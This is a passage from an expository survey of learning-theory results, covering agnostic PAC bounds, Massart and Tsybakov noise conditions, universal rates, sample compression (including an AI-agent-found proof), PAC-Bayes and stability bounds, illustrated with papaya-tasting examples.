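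Leave-one-out prediction starts from Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth's one-inclusion graph for the realizable setting. For example, thresholds can label four papayas sorted by softness in five ways, from all bad to all tasty. The graph has a point for each labeling and links two points if their labelings differ on just one papaya, so here it is a chain of five points and four links.

Suppose we hide the taste of one of the four papayas. The other three tastes either determine the hidden one or leave two linked labelings possible, in which case a prediction picks one of the two. A prediction method therefore amounts to drawing an arrow on every link, pointing to the labeling it picks. If we hide each papaya in turn, the method makes one error for each arrow that leads away from the true labeling. When all the arrows point the same way along the chain, at most one leaves each labeling, so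 the method makes at most one error in four predictions. A new papaya and n tasted ones are equally likely to come in any order, so the same argument gives an expected risk of at most 1/(n + 1). For any class of VC dimension d, some choice of arrows has at most d leaving each labeling, so the expected risk is at most d/(n + 1).

With noise, there may be no rule in the class that produces the true labeling. Mathiasen and colleagues therefore draw arrows between all 2ⁿ labelings, as Philip Long did in 1999. If the best rule in the class makes k errors on a labeling, at most k + 120√(dk) + 7,202d arrows leave it. The leave-one-out error rate is then at most the lowest empirical risk in the class plus two terms of the optimal order. In Long's version, up to 15 arrows could leave a labeling for each of the k errors, so the first term of the resulting risk bound would have been 15L*.

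The proof that such arrows exist first divides each link between its two ends. It hides a random set of papayas, fits the best rule in the class to the rest, and checks whether that rule is right about a hidden papaya. When the papaya on which the two ends differ is hidden, their labelings look identical and lead to the same fitted rule. That rule is wrong for exactly one of them, so the two shares of the link add up to one. Each labeling's shares total at most k plus a term that measures how well the class fits random labels. Hall's theorem, a result in combinatorics, then converts the shares into arrows.

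**Averaging.** A one-inclusion method can fail badly on rare samples, so the learner applies the leave-one-out method to the first k papayas, then to the first k + 1, and so on up to 2k − 1, where k is a third of the sample size. It averages the k predictions into a score between −1 and 1. The next papaya in the sequence is a fresh test case for each prediction method, and the proof uses these tests to show that the average risk is close to the leave-one-out bound with high probability.

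The learner still has to threshold the score to predict "tasty" or "not tasty". A cut-off chosen uniformly at random between −1 and 1 has, on average, exactly the risk of a randomised rule that follows the score, so at least one cut-off does at least as well. The learner picks the cut-off with the fewest errors on the last third of the sample. Cut-offs form such a simple class that this adds no logarithm of n to the bound. Choosing the cut-off this way also avoids the doubling of the risk that a majority vote can cause.

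### Noiseless labels and unanswered cases

Two other papers from 2026 study variants of the agnostic setting. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where each input always has the same label, but the true labeling may lie outside the class. For example, a detailed medical scan may settle whether an abnormality is present even if no rule in the class classifies every scan correctly.

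Without noise, a learner can memorize the labels of the inputs it has seen and use any fixed rule from the class on the rest. The best rule in the class can beat this method only on inputs where it disagrees with the fixed rule. The diameter K of the class is the largest number of inputs on which any two of its rules disagree. After n examples, the expected excess risk is at most K/(en), by the same calculation as for the guidebook. On the order of K/ε examples are therefore enough to reduce it to ε. Earlier work had obtained a similar bound.

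Ben-David and colleagues combine memorisation with ERM and reduce the factor K in the number of examples to its cube root, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on d and δ. They also construct classes for which this is the best possible. Suppose there are 1,000 varieties and the class contains only "every variety tastes good" and "every variety tastes bad", so K = 1,000 and d = 1. For ε = 1%, the new bound is of order 1,000 examples, compared with 100,000 for memorisation and 10,000 for ordinary agnostic learning. The improvement doesn't extend to half-planes, because two of them can disagree on infinitely many inputs. When the diameter K is infinite, learning requires of order 1/ε² examples even if the labels are noiseless.

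Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, considers rules that leave some inputs unanswered, such as a half-plane that does not classify papayas too close to its line. A missing answer counts as an error. ERM is not guaranteed to learn such classes even when their VC dimension is finite. Zou's learner, which adapts the averaging and thresholding of Mathiasen and colleagues, needs on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples. This matches the known lower bound and removes a factor of ln²(d/ε) from the previous best result.

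### What "optimal up to constants" hides

All of these theorems ignore constant factors, and the constants in the proofs are enormous. Suppose the newcomer wants a half-plane problem, with d = 3, solved to a risk of 5% with δ = 0.05, and some half-plane is perfect. The majority-of-three theorem requires 10⁷ × (3 + 3.0)/0.05, or about 1.2 billion papayas. For plain ERM, Høgsgaard quotes the classical bound

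L(ĥ) ≤ 2(d log₂(2en/d) + log₂(2/δ)) / n,

which requires about 1,600. The classical bound has the worse order, but with d = 3 and δ = 0.05 it remains the smaller of the two until n has about three million digits.

The agnostic constant is even larger. With L* = 20% and the same d and δ, the theorem of Mathiasen and colleagues guarantees an excess risk of at most 5 percentage points with a sample of about 3 × 10¹⁹ papayas. The 1971 bound of Vapnik and Chervonenkis guarantees the same for ERM with about 570,000. Larsen's theorem for bagging doesn't specify its constant.

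These figures reflect how loose the proofs are, and nobody has shown that the learners need nearly that much data. For the half-plane problem with a perfect rule, the lower bound is about 59 papayas and the classical upper bound about 1,600, so the true requirement lies between them. The theorems therefore don't settle whether the newcomer should split 1,600 papayas three ways and vote or run ERM once on all of them.

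For the expected risk in the realizable setting, the known upper and lower bounds are much closer together. Devroye and Lugosi quote a lower bound of ((d − 1)/(2en))(1 − 1/n), and the one-inclusion graph gives an upper bound of d/(n + 1). When d and n are large, the two differ by a factor of 2e, or about 5.4.

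## When does excess risk shrink faster than the worst case allows?

The worst-case lower bound on excess risk, of order √(d/n), comes from distributions on which rules have nearly equal risk but disagree about many papayas. Often, though, the rules with risk close to the best rule's also make nearly the same predictions. We can then use a sample to compare their risks much more precisely than we can estimate the risk of any one of them, and the excess risk can shrink almost as fast as 1/n.

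### Comparing two rules where they disagree

ERM only has to rank rules correctly, and a papaya on which two rules agree adds the same loss to both. Suppose two rules each err on about 20% of papayas but disagree on only 1%. In a sample of 10,000 papayas, the empirical risk of each rule has a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. The difference between the two empirical risks depends only on the 100 or so papayas where the rules disagree, so its standard deviation is at most 0.1 points.

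Hoeffding's inequality ignores this. For an average of quantities between −1 and 1, its one-sided margin is √(2 ln(1/δ)/n), whatever their variance σ². An inequality due to the mathematician Sergei Bernstein takes the variance into account and gives the margin

√( 2σ² ln(1/δ) / n ) + 4 ln(1/δ) / (3n).

For the two rules and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin is 2.4 points and Bernstein's is 0.3.

The relevant variance is that of the difference in loss. A rule's own loss can vary a lot even when its excess risk is small. *Algorithmic Stability I* (2026) gives the example of yes/no classification with noisy labels.

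### Three conditions

To turn this into a rate, we need to relate a rule's excess risk to how often it disagrees with the best rule. Suppose that 75% of the papayas with a certain colour and softness taste good and 25% taste bad. The Bayes rule always predicts the more likely label, so it calls these papayas good and errs on 25% of them. A rule that calls them bad errs on 75%, and the 50-point difference equals the gap between the probabilities of the two labels.

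Massart's condition says that the class contains the Bayes rule and that the lead is at least some τ > 0 for every input. A rule that disagrees with the Bayes rule on a share D of papayas then has an excess risk r of at least τD, so D is at most r/τ. The variance of the difference in loss is at most D, and hence at most r/τ as well. ERM's rule does at least as well as the best rule on the sample, so its excess risk cannot be larger than Bernstein's margin. With a failure probability of δ/|H| for each rule,

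r ≤ √( 2(r/τ) ln(|H|/δ) / n ) + 4 ln(|H|/δ) / (3n).

The excess risk now appears on both sides. If we drop the small last term, square both sides and divide by r, we get r ≤ 2 ln(|H|/δ)/(τn), which shrinks like 1/n.

Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk bounds for statistical learning*, prove the corresponding result for infinite classes. ERM's expected excess risk is of order d/(τn), up to a logarithm, and no learner can guarantee less than the smaller of √(d/n) and d/(τn), up to a constant. The condition stops helping once τ falls below √(d/n), which is 1.7 points for half-planes and 10,000 papayas. Above that level, it can help even when the noise is heavy. If the lead is exactly 50 points everywhere, the best rule errs on 25% of papayas. A bound that improves only when L* is small does not help in that case, but the rate is still d/n up to the logarithm.

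A minimum lead for every input is a lot to ask. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, mention blurry images and ambiguous text, for which the right label may be almost a coin toss. The condition of Alexandre Tsybakov allows such cases if they are rare. The share of inputs with a lead of at most t must be no more than B·t^(α/(1−α)) for every t > 0, where B is a constant and α lies between 0 and 1. This is equivalent to D ≤ c·r^α for some constant c. At α = 0 the condition is empty, and in the limit α = 1 it becomes Massart's. The calculation above now gives, as Bousquet and colleagues show for finite classes, an excess risk of order

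( ln(|H|/δ) / n )^(1/(2−α)).

For example, suppose softness is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the percentage of papayas that taste good equals their softness. The best threshold is 50. The lead, which is the gap between the probabilities of the two labels, is at most t for a share t of the papayas, so α = ½. A threshold of 60 disagrees with the best threshold on a tenth of the papayas, but the lead there averages only 10 percentage points, so the excess risk is one percentage point. For any threshold in this example, the excess risk r equals D², where D is the share of papayas on which it disagrees with the best threshold.

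The Bernstein condition applies to any bounded loss. It requires constants c and β, with β between 0 and 1, such that for every rule in the class, the variance of the difference in loss between that rule and the best rule in the class is at most c·r^β, where r is the rule's excess risk over the best one. According to *Fast rates in statistical and online learning* (2015), Tsybakov's condition is the special case of 0-1 loss with the Bayes rule in the class.

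The condition fails when very different rules have nearly equal risk, which can happen even without noise. Suppose that colour and softness completely determine a papaya's taste, but the class contains only "every papaya tastes good" and "no papaya tastes good". If 50.5% of papayas taste good, the two rules disagree on every papaya, yet their risks differ by only one percentage point. Telling them apart is as hard as detecting a slight bias in a coin, so the excess risk shrinks only at the worst-case rate of 1/√n.

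The next table shows these results for 1,000 possible thresholds on softness, in steps of 0.1, with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. The two middle rows come from solving the inequality for r with its constants included.

| What holds on the island | Order in n | Excess risk at most (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing assumed | n^(−1/2) | 3.7 |
| Chance of tasting good equals softness (α = ½) | n^(−2/3) | 1.8 |
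| Lead of at least 50 points everywhere | n^(−1) | 0.6 |
| Some threshold makes no errors | n^(−1) | 0.1 |

The fast rate applies only to excess risk over the best rule. Bousquet and colleagues point out that the gap between empirical and true risk still shrinks like 1/√n. On the island in the second row, the newcomer's threshold errs on at least 25% of papayas, and an estimate of that error rate from 10,000 papayas has a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points.

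For infinite classes, the known upper and lower bounds under Tsybakov's condition differed by a logarithmic factor for twenty years. Hanneke, Wang and Xu removed this factor for every α strictly between 0 and 1, so the best possible excess risk is of order ((d + ln(1/δ))/n)^(1/(2−α)). Their learner divides the inputs into regions with roughly similar noise levels and returns a rule from the class that meets an error constraint in each region. Requiring the learner to return a rule from the class does not worsen the rate here, although it does for some classes in the realizable setting. Massart and Nédélec proved that, under Massart's condition, no learner can avoid the logarithmic factor for half-planes if τ is a fixed number below 1.

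### Localisation

Localisation restricts attention to the rules that ERM could still return, so the margin no longer has to cover the whole class.

On the island where the chance of tasting good equals softness, the newcomer can start with the trivial bound of 100% on the excess risk. Bernstein's inequality lowers the bound to 4.6 points. A threshold within that bound disagrees with the best one on at most 21% of papayas. This limits the variance, and putting the smaller variance into the same inequality gives 2.2 points. The next round gives 1.8 points, where the bound settles. This is the fixed point of the inequality, the value r for which the inequality returns r. Every round relies on the same event, so the failure probability stays at δ.

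For infinite classes, local Rademacher complexity replaces ln|H|. It measures how well the class can fit random labels using only rules whose loss has a mean squared difference of at most r from the best rule's loss. Without this limit, the complexity of a class with two very different rules is at least of order 1/√n, because one of them will by chance fit random labels a little better than the other. For a class of VC dimension d, Bousquet and colleagues give a local complexity of order √(r·d ln n/n). This equals r at a fixed point of order d ln n/n, and under Tsybakov's condition the excess risk is of the order of that fixed point raised to the power 1/(2−α).

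### Squared loss

When the loss is a squared difference, the shape of the class can take the place of a noise condition. Consider predicting a baby's birth weight from ultrasound measurements, with predictions and weights rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A class is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its rules. Let f* be the best rule in such a class and f any other. Every blend of the two is in the class, so moving slightly from f* towards f can't reduce the risk. Expanding the square then shows that

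L(f) − L(f*) ≥ E[(f − f*)²].

If y is the true weight, the difference in loss is (f − f*)(f + f* − 2y), which is at most 2|f − f*| in absolute value. Its variance is therefore at most 4E[(f − f*)²]. The expectation E[(f − f*)²] is at most the excess risk. Intuitively, two rules that are far apart can't both be nearly best, because their average would have lower risk than either. The variance is therefore at most four times the excess risk for every distribution, which is the Bernstein condition with β = 1.

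Yes/no rules have no such averages, since there is no label halfway between "tasty" and "not tasty". Squared loss has the same problem if the class isn't convex. For example, if the class contains only the constant predictions 0 and 1, and outcomes average about ½, the two rules nearly tie. Liang, Rakhlin and Sridharan (2015), in *Learning with Square Loss*, analyse a remedy that runs ERM twice, first on the class and then on all blends of the winner with another rule in the class. They bound the excess risk by an "offset" Rademacher complexity, which takes each rule's fit to random noise and subtracts a penalty proportional to the rule's squared size. For predictions from a weighted sum of p features, this gives a rate of order p/n under mild conditions. *Localization, Convexity, and Star Aggregation* (2021) extends the approach to other curved losses, including the logistic loss.

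### One island instead of the worst

The worst-case lower bounds use a different distribution for each sample size. In the earlier example of 100 varieties that each taste good 55% or 45% of the time, 10,000 papayas left an average excess risk of 1.6 points. If the newcomer buys a million papayas on that island, each variety is tasted about 10,000 times, and the chance that its majority is wrong is below one in 10²². The lower bound for a million papayas uses a different island, where the varieties taste good 50.5% or 49.5% of the time.

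In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) fixed the distribution and asked how fast the expected risk falls as n grows. They call a class learnable at rate R(n) if a single learner has an expected risk of at most C·R(cn) on every realizable distribution, where the constants C and c may depend on the distribution. They proved that the optimal rate for any class with at least three rules is either e^(−n), 1/n or arbitrarily slow.

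Thresholds show the difference between the first two. Suppose that a papaya tastes good if it has at least some unknown number of seeds, and the learner sets its threshold at the lowest seed count among the good papayas in the sample. Seed counts are whole numbers, so some count is the lowest that any good papaya has. Once the sample contains a papaya with that count, the learned rule is perfect. If 2% of papayas have it, the chance of missing it in 500 purchases is 0.98^500, or about 1 in 24,000. If the threshold is on softness instead, there may be no such lowest value, because a slightly harder good papaya may always turn up. The interval of uncertainty then shrinks like 1/n on some distributions, and no learner can do better on all of them.

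An infinite Littlestone tree separates the two cases. It is an endless plan for asking about one input after another in which, at every stage, some rule in the class fits all the answers so far, whatever they are. For softness, the plan is a binary search that asks about 50, then 25 or 75, and so on. For seed counts no such plan exists, because once a papaya with 800 seeds turns out to taste good, only finitely many thresholds remain. Classes without an infinite Littlestone tree have exponential rates. The others have a rate of 1/n unless they have an infinite "VCL tree", in which the k-th question is about k inputs at once and every combination of answers remains possible. Classes with an infinite VCL tree can require arbitrarily slow learning.

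The VC dimension does not determine which of these cases applies. Suppose there are infinitely many papaya farms, farm k grows k varieties, and each rule calls some varieties from a single farm tasty and everything else bad. The rules shatter each farm's varieties, so d is infinite and the class is not PAC learnable. Yet a learner can predict "not tasty" until it tastes a good papaya. That papaya identifies the farm and leaves finitely many rules, so the learner's error falls exponentially on every realizable island. For a given accuracy, though, no single sample size is enough for every island.

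ERM is no longer a safe choice. If no papaya on an island tastes good, an ERM learner that predicts taste from seed count may set its threshold just above the highest count in the sample, and its error can then fall only like 1/n. For classes with infinite VC dimension, ERM's error can fall arbitrarily slowly even where another learner's error falls exponentially.

Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, completed the theory for the agnostic setting. Excess risk shrinks exponentially for finite classes. For infinite classes without an infinite Littlestone tree, the rate can be as close to exponential as desired but not exponential. For classes with an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree, excess risk shrinks faster than 1/√n on each distribution, though no particular faster rate holds for all distributions. For all other classes, it can shrink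 arbitrarily slowly. Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, found that the rate for ERM is exponential if the class is finite, faster than 1/√n if the class is infinite with finite VC dimension, and possibly arbitrarily slow otherwise.

### Using a condition that nobody can check

All these rates except the one for squared loss depend on facts about an unknown distribution. Bousquet and colleagues note that c and α in the noise conditions generally can't be estimated. A sample of 10,000 papayas can easily miss a rare variety that tastes good exactly half the time, which is enough to violate Massart's condition. The newcomer also has to assume that the class contains the Bayes rule. Sometimes the newcomer can learn such facts from how the data were collected. For example, if a tester is known to record the wrong taste at random 10% of the time and taste is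 otherwise a function of softness, the lead is 80 points. Without such knowledge, the newcomer can't guarantee an excess risk of 0.6 points.

Universal rates are even harder to turn into a number. Hanneke and Moran's proof for finite classes bounds the expected excess risk by 2|H|e^(−nε²/2), where ε is the difference in risk between the best rule and the next best. With 1,000 rules and a difference of one percentage point, that bound exceeds 100% until n reaches about 152,000. The newcomer also doesn't know how large the difference is.

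The learner doesn't need to know α to benefit from the condition. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) works the same way whatever α is, so it gets the faster rate on any distribution where the condition holds and keeps the worst-case guarantee elsewhere. But a learner who doesn't know α can't tell in advance how many samples a given accuracy requires, because that number depends on α.

Once the sample is drawn, the data can supply some of the missing information. On the island where the chance of tasting good equals softness, the general bound for 1,000 thresholds implies that the best one has an empirical risk within 3.7 points of the lowest. The thresholds that qualify run from about 31 to 69, so the best threshold and the winner disagree on roughly a fifth of the papayas. With the variance this implies, Bernstein's inequality lowers the bound on the excess risk to a little over 2 points,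 without any assumption about the noise. *Local Rademacher complexities* (2005) generalizes this idea by computing the complexity from the data, using only rules with small empirical error. *Local Rademacher complexities and oracle inequalities in risk minimization* (2007) constructs data-dependent bounds on the excess risk itself, which have the correct order in many examples. These bounds stay wide if the rules that fit well disagree on many cases.

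## Can a guarantee depend on the chosen rule or the algorithm instead of the whole class?

Most of the bounds so far depend on how rich a set of rules is, whether that set is the whole class or only the part close to the best rule. The margin covers every rule in the set, including rules that the learner's method would never return. The margin in the description-length bound depends instead on the weight of the chosen rule. Three other approaches also depend on the learner's output or method. Sample compression bounds depend on how many examples are enough to rebuild the learned rule. PAC-Bayes bounds depend on how far the learner's final weighting of the rules is from one it fixed before seeing the data. Algorithmic stability bounds depend on how much the result can change when one example changes.

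### Rules that a few examples determine

Suppose a papaya tastes good exactly when its colour and softness lie within some rectangle. The newcomer tastes 1,000 papayas and draws the smallest rectangle that contains all the good ones. At most four papayas determine that rectangle: the palest, the darkest, the hardest and the softest of the good ones. Someone who has only those papayas can redraw the rectangle and correctly state the taste of all the others.

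Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth turned this observation into a general method in 1986. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*, define a sample compression scheme as a pair of functions. The compressor takes any sample that some rule in the class fits perfectly, selects at most k of its examples, and may add a short string of bits. The reconstructor turns the selected examples and the bits into a rule that must correctly label every example in the original sample, including those the compressor left out. The limit k must be the same for every sample size.

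A bound on the risk follows from the union bound. Choose four places in the sample before tasting anything, say the 3rd, 17th, 256th and 801st papayas. The rectangle that the reconstructor draws from those four does not depend on the other 996, so they are fresh test cases for it. If its risk exceeds ε, it gets all 996 right with probability at most (1 − ε)^996. There are about 41 billion ways to choose four places, so the probability that any of them gives such a misleading rectangle is at most 41 billion times as large. The newcomer's rectangle always comes from one of these choices. (If fewer than four papayas determine it, any others can fill the remaining places.)

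In general, write C(n,k) for the number of ways to choose k of the n examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rebuilt rule satisfies

L(ĥ) ≤ ( ln C(n,k) + ln(1/δ) ) / (n − k).

If the rule can be rebuilt from four of 1,000 papayas and δ = 0.05, the compression bound on its error is 2.8%. The classical VC bound for ERM, with d = 4 for rectangles, gives 9.4% on the same sample. The strip argument gives 1.8%, but it uses the geometry of rectangles, whereas the compression argument works for any class with a compression scheme. If the scheme also stores a string of b bits, the numerator of the bound grows by b ln 2. If the rebuilt rule misclassifies some of the remaining examples, Hoeffding's inequality can replace (1 − ε)^996, and the bound becomes the rule's error rate on the 996 remaining examples plus 11.7 percentage points.

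The learner doesn't have to know k in advance, because it can share δ among all possible values of k. The bound then depends on the particular run. The perceptron, a method for learning half-spaces, goes through the examples and adjusts its rule only when it misclassifies one. The examples that led to an adjustment determine the final rule. If the inputs have length 1 and some half-space through the origin separates the two labels by a distance γ, there are at most 1/γ² adjustments, even with infinitely many features. Suppose a run on 10,000 examples ends with a rule that fits them all after 20 adjustments. There are at most 10,000^20 possible lists of adjustments, and with δ = 0.05 the bound on the risk is 1.9%. After 200 adjustments, the bound would be 19%. The calculation doesn't use the VC dimension, which may be infinite.

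### The sample compression conjecture

Littlestone and Warmuth showed that a class with a compression scheme is PAC learnable, and asked whether, conversely, every class of finite VC dimension d has a scheme whose size depends only on d. Early general schemes kept on the order of d ln n examples, which grows with the sample size n. In 1995 Sally Floyd and Warmuth conjectured that a constant times d examples always suffice. In 2016 Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff found the first general scheme whose size doesn't depend on n, but that size is exponential in d. In November 2026 Cai and colleagues reduced the size to order d² ln² d examples and d ln² d bits.

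Like Moran and Yehudayoff's scheme, the new one rebuilds a weighted vote of rules from the class, so the reconstructor must recover both the rules and their weights.

The compressor specifies the voters by selecting a set W of inputs from the sample, without their labels. By Sauer's lemma, the class can label W in at most (|W| + 1)^d ways. Given only W, the reconstructor takes the first rule that produces each labeling, with all the rules ordered in advance. Moran and Yehudayoff instead encoded the voters one by one, and the number they needed could be exponential in d.

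To specify the weights, the compressor starts with some weighting of the voters and finds the sample example where the wrong voters have the most total weight. It reduces those voters' weights and repeats. After on the order of d ln d rounds, a majority vote using the average of the weightings is correct on every sample example. The compressor passes on the examples it used, with their labels, and the reconstructor repeats the calculation. This works if some weighting of the voters puts at most a quarter of its weight on wrong voters at every sample example.

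The difficult part is finding a W for which such a weighting exists. The compressor starts with no inputs in W and all the weight on one rule that fits the sample. At every stage, W divides the class into groups of rules that label it identically, and only the first rule in each group is a voter. In each round, the compressor shifts weight towards the front of the groups while keeping the weight on wrong rules small at every sample example. There are then two possibilities:

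- A final batch of inputs splits the groups so that the voters carry at least a quarter of the weight, and the compressor can stop.
- Otherwise, a batch of order d ln d inputs splits the groups so that the weight is spread more evenly among them. Entropy, which measures this spread, rises by at least 1/128 of a bit.

The entropy is at most d log₂(|W| + 1), which grows only logarithmically as inputs are added. The second case can therefore occur in only order d ln d rounds, and the batches total order d² ln² d inputs.

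The researchers asked Cogentic, a system that coordinates many AI agents, to resolve the conjecture, and it found this proof without hints or other human help. The agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model and cost about $344 in total. Their first scheme had a size of order d¹⁶, ignoring logarithmic factors, and they reduced this to d⁶, d³ and finally d². The researchers then simplified the proof and related it to earlier work.

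Floyd and Warmuth's conjecture is still open (Chernikov, 2026, *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes*). Some classes need d examples, and nobody has found a yes/no class that needs more. The vote in the new scheme may also be a rule outside the class. Chernikov constructs schemes that always return a rule from the class, but their size is exponential in d. When the number of labels is unlimited, learnability does not guarantee a scheme of bounded size, since Pabbaraju has constructed a learnable class without one.

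The new theorem matters because it shows that, for yes/no rules, every sample a learnable class can fit has a summary whose size is polynomial in d, however large the sample is. It doesn't improve the best guarantees on risk. Combined with the compression bound, it gives a sample complexity that grows roughly like d², while the optimal one grows like d. The constants in the proof are also large. For rectangles, they allow W to contain more than 77 billion inputs, although four examples are enough.

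### PAC-Bayes: a distribution in place of a rule

Weights on individual rules cannot cover all the thresholds on a line. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this by letting the learner return a probability distribution over rules instead of a single rule. The newcomer predicts a papaya's taste by drawing a threshold at random from this distribution and applying it. John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson analysed a learner of this kind in the late 1990s, and David McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds soon afterwards.

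The learner fixes one distribution π, the prior, before seeing the data. After seeing them it chooses another, ρ, the posterior. The bound depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two,

KL(ρ‖π) = the average of ln( ρ(h)/π(h) ) over rules h drawn from ρ.

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero if ρ equals π. Suppose the prior spreads thresholds on softness evenly from 0 to 100. A posterior that spreads them evenly from 49 to 51 is 50 times as dense there, so the divergence is ln 50, or 3.9. A posterior that puts all its probability on one threshold has infinite divergence. In a finite class, the divergence for a single rule is ln(1/π(h)), the same term as in the weighted union bound. If 20 of 1,000 equally weighted thresholds fit the sample about equally well, choosing one of them gives a divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9, and spreading the posterior evenly over all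 20 gives 3.9. The bound is therefore tighter when many rules fit well.

The proof uses the change-of-measure inequality. For any bounded function f of the rules, and for every ρ,

E_ρ[ f(h) ] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln E_π[ e^(f(h)) ],

where E_ρ and E_π are averages over rules drawn from ρ and π. The inequality holds because the difference between the two sides is itself a KL divergence. It is the divergence between ρ and a version of the prior that weights each rule by e^(f(h)). Intuitively, a posterior can concentrate on rules with high values of f only if such rules are common under the prior, which makes the last term large, or if it moves far from the prior, which makes the divergence large.

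Write Δ(h) for the generalisation gap L(h) − L̂(h). A bound of McAllester's type follows in four steps.

1. For a single fixed rule, Hoeffding's inequality makes large gaps so rare that the average of e^((2n−1)Δ(h)²) over samples is at most 4n.
2. The same limit applies after averaging over rules drawn from the prior, because the prior doesn't depend on the sample. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ over samples, the prior average of e^((2n−1)Δ(h)²) is at most 4n/δ.
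3. On any such sample, the change-of-measure inequality with f = (2n − 1)Δ² gives, for every posterior at once, E_ρ[ (2n − 1)Δ(h)² ] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln(4n/δ).
4. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares. Dividing by 2n − 1 and taking the square root therefore bounds the average gap.

A sharper calculation in the first step, due to Andreas Maurer, replaces 4n with 2√n. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior then satisfies

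E_ρ[ L(h) ] ≤ E_ρ[ L̂(h) ] + √( (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n − 1) ).

For a divergence of 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 3.0 percentage points. With the cruder 4n, the bound would be 3.4 points. If the prior and posterior are both uniform, a divergence of 10 means that the posterior covers about one part in 22,000 of the prior's range.

### Why nobody has to believe the prior

In Bayesian statistics, a prior expresses how plausible each rule is before the data arrive. The PAC-Bayes proof uses the prior only in its second step, which requires only that the prior not depend on the sample. As with the weights in the union bound, a poor choice loosens the bound without making it false. For the posterior between 49 and 51, a prior that is even from 0 to 100 gives a margin of 2.5 points, a better-informed one from 40 to 60 gives 2.3, and one that covers only 0 to 10 gives an infinite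 margin. The newcomer may use half the papayas to choose a prior, as long as the bound uses only the other half.

The posterior doesn't have to follow Bayes's rule either, since the bound covers every distribution the learner could choose. For a closely related inequality, Alquier shows that the distribution with the smallest bound has a Bayesian form. It multiplies each rule's prior weight by e^(−tL̂(h)), where t is a positive number, so the factor shrinks exponentially as the rule's fit gets worse. The inequality requires the learner to fix t in advance or split δ across several values of t.

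The guarantee applies to the average risk of rules drawn from the posterior. To get a single rule under squared loss, one can average the predictions, which gives a risk no higher than the average risk. In yes/no classification, a weighted majority vote has at most twice the average risk. One can also draw a single rule h and keep it. Alquier's bound for that case holds with high probability over the sample and the draw together, and replaces the divergence with ln(ρ(h)/π(h)).

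A version that holds only on average over samples leads to information-theoretic bounds. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the expected gap is at most √(K/(2n)), where K is the average divergence over samples. K is smallest when the prior is the average of the posteriors the learner would choose on all possible samples. It then equals the mutual information between the sample and the learned rule, which measures how much the rule reveals about the data. A learner that returns one of 1,000 rules has mutual information of at most ln 1,000, so with 10,000 examples its expected gap is at most 1.9 percentage points. If softness varies continuously, a deterministic learner that sets its threshold at an exact softness measurement has infinite mutual information, and the bound is vacuous. The exact mutual information also depends on the unknown distribution.

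### Algorithmic stability

Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds depend on the learner's output, whereas stability is a property of the learning method itself. Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff gave the standard definition in 2002. A method is uniformly stable with parameter β if replacing any one example in any sample changes the learned rule's loss on every possible case by at most β.

Suppose the learner predicts every baby's birth weight as the average weight in the sample, with weights rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Replacing one baby moves the average by at most 1/n, which changes the squared loss on any case by at most 2/n, so β = 2/n. In yes/no classification, the loss on a case either stays the same or changes by 1, so any deterministic method whose predictions depend on its data has β = 1. Useful uniform stability therefore requires a graded loss or a learner that makes random choices.

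Stability limits the average gap between true and empirical risk. To see why, suppose we train one rule on a sample that includes baby A and another on the same sample with a new baby B in A's place, then test both rules on A. The first rule's loss is one of the terms in the empirical risk. The second rule was not trained on A, so on average its loss equals the true risk. Because the two samples differ in one example, stability implies that the losses differ by at most β. Averaging over all n babies in the sample shows that the expected gap is at most β.

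The stability argument doesn't involve the hypothesis class. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, contrasts this with uniform convergence, which has to control every rule even though only the selected one matters. Stability can even help with methods that fit the sample perfectly, such as predicting from the single most similar case. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019) point out in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* that Luc Devroye and Terry Wagner used a form of stability to analyse such nearest-neighbour methods in 1979.

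### From the average to a single sample

A bound on the expected gap doesn't show how large the gap can be on an unlucky sample. Bousquet and Elisseeff used McDiarmid's inequality to bound the gap with high probability. Replacing one example changes the gap by at most about 2β + 1/n, so over n examples the gap can fluctuate by order √n times that amount. The resulting β√n term shrinks like 1/√n when β is of order 1/n, as in the birth-weight example, but it doesn't shrink when β is of order 1/√n.

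That case is common in practice. A learner with many features often adds a penalty to the empirical risk, equal to λ times the squared size of the rule's coefficients. For suitable convex losses, β is then of order 1/(λn). A larger penalty makes the method more stable but moves its output further from the best rule, which adds excess risk of order λ. The two effects balance when λ is of order 1/√n, which makes β of order 1/√n too.

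Researchers therefore tried to remove the factor √n. Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, proved a bound that shrinks with β however large n is, but only like √β. Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, made the bound proportional to β but introduced two logarithms of n. Bousquet and colleagues removed one of the logarithms, and Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, removed the other. The table shows the bounds, without constant factors, for losses between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05.

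| Bound | Order of the gap | n = 10,000, β = 0.01 | n = 1,000,000, β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | β√(n ln(1/δ)) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) | 175 points | 173 points |
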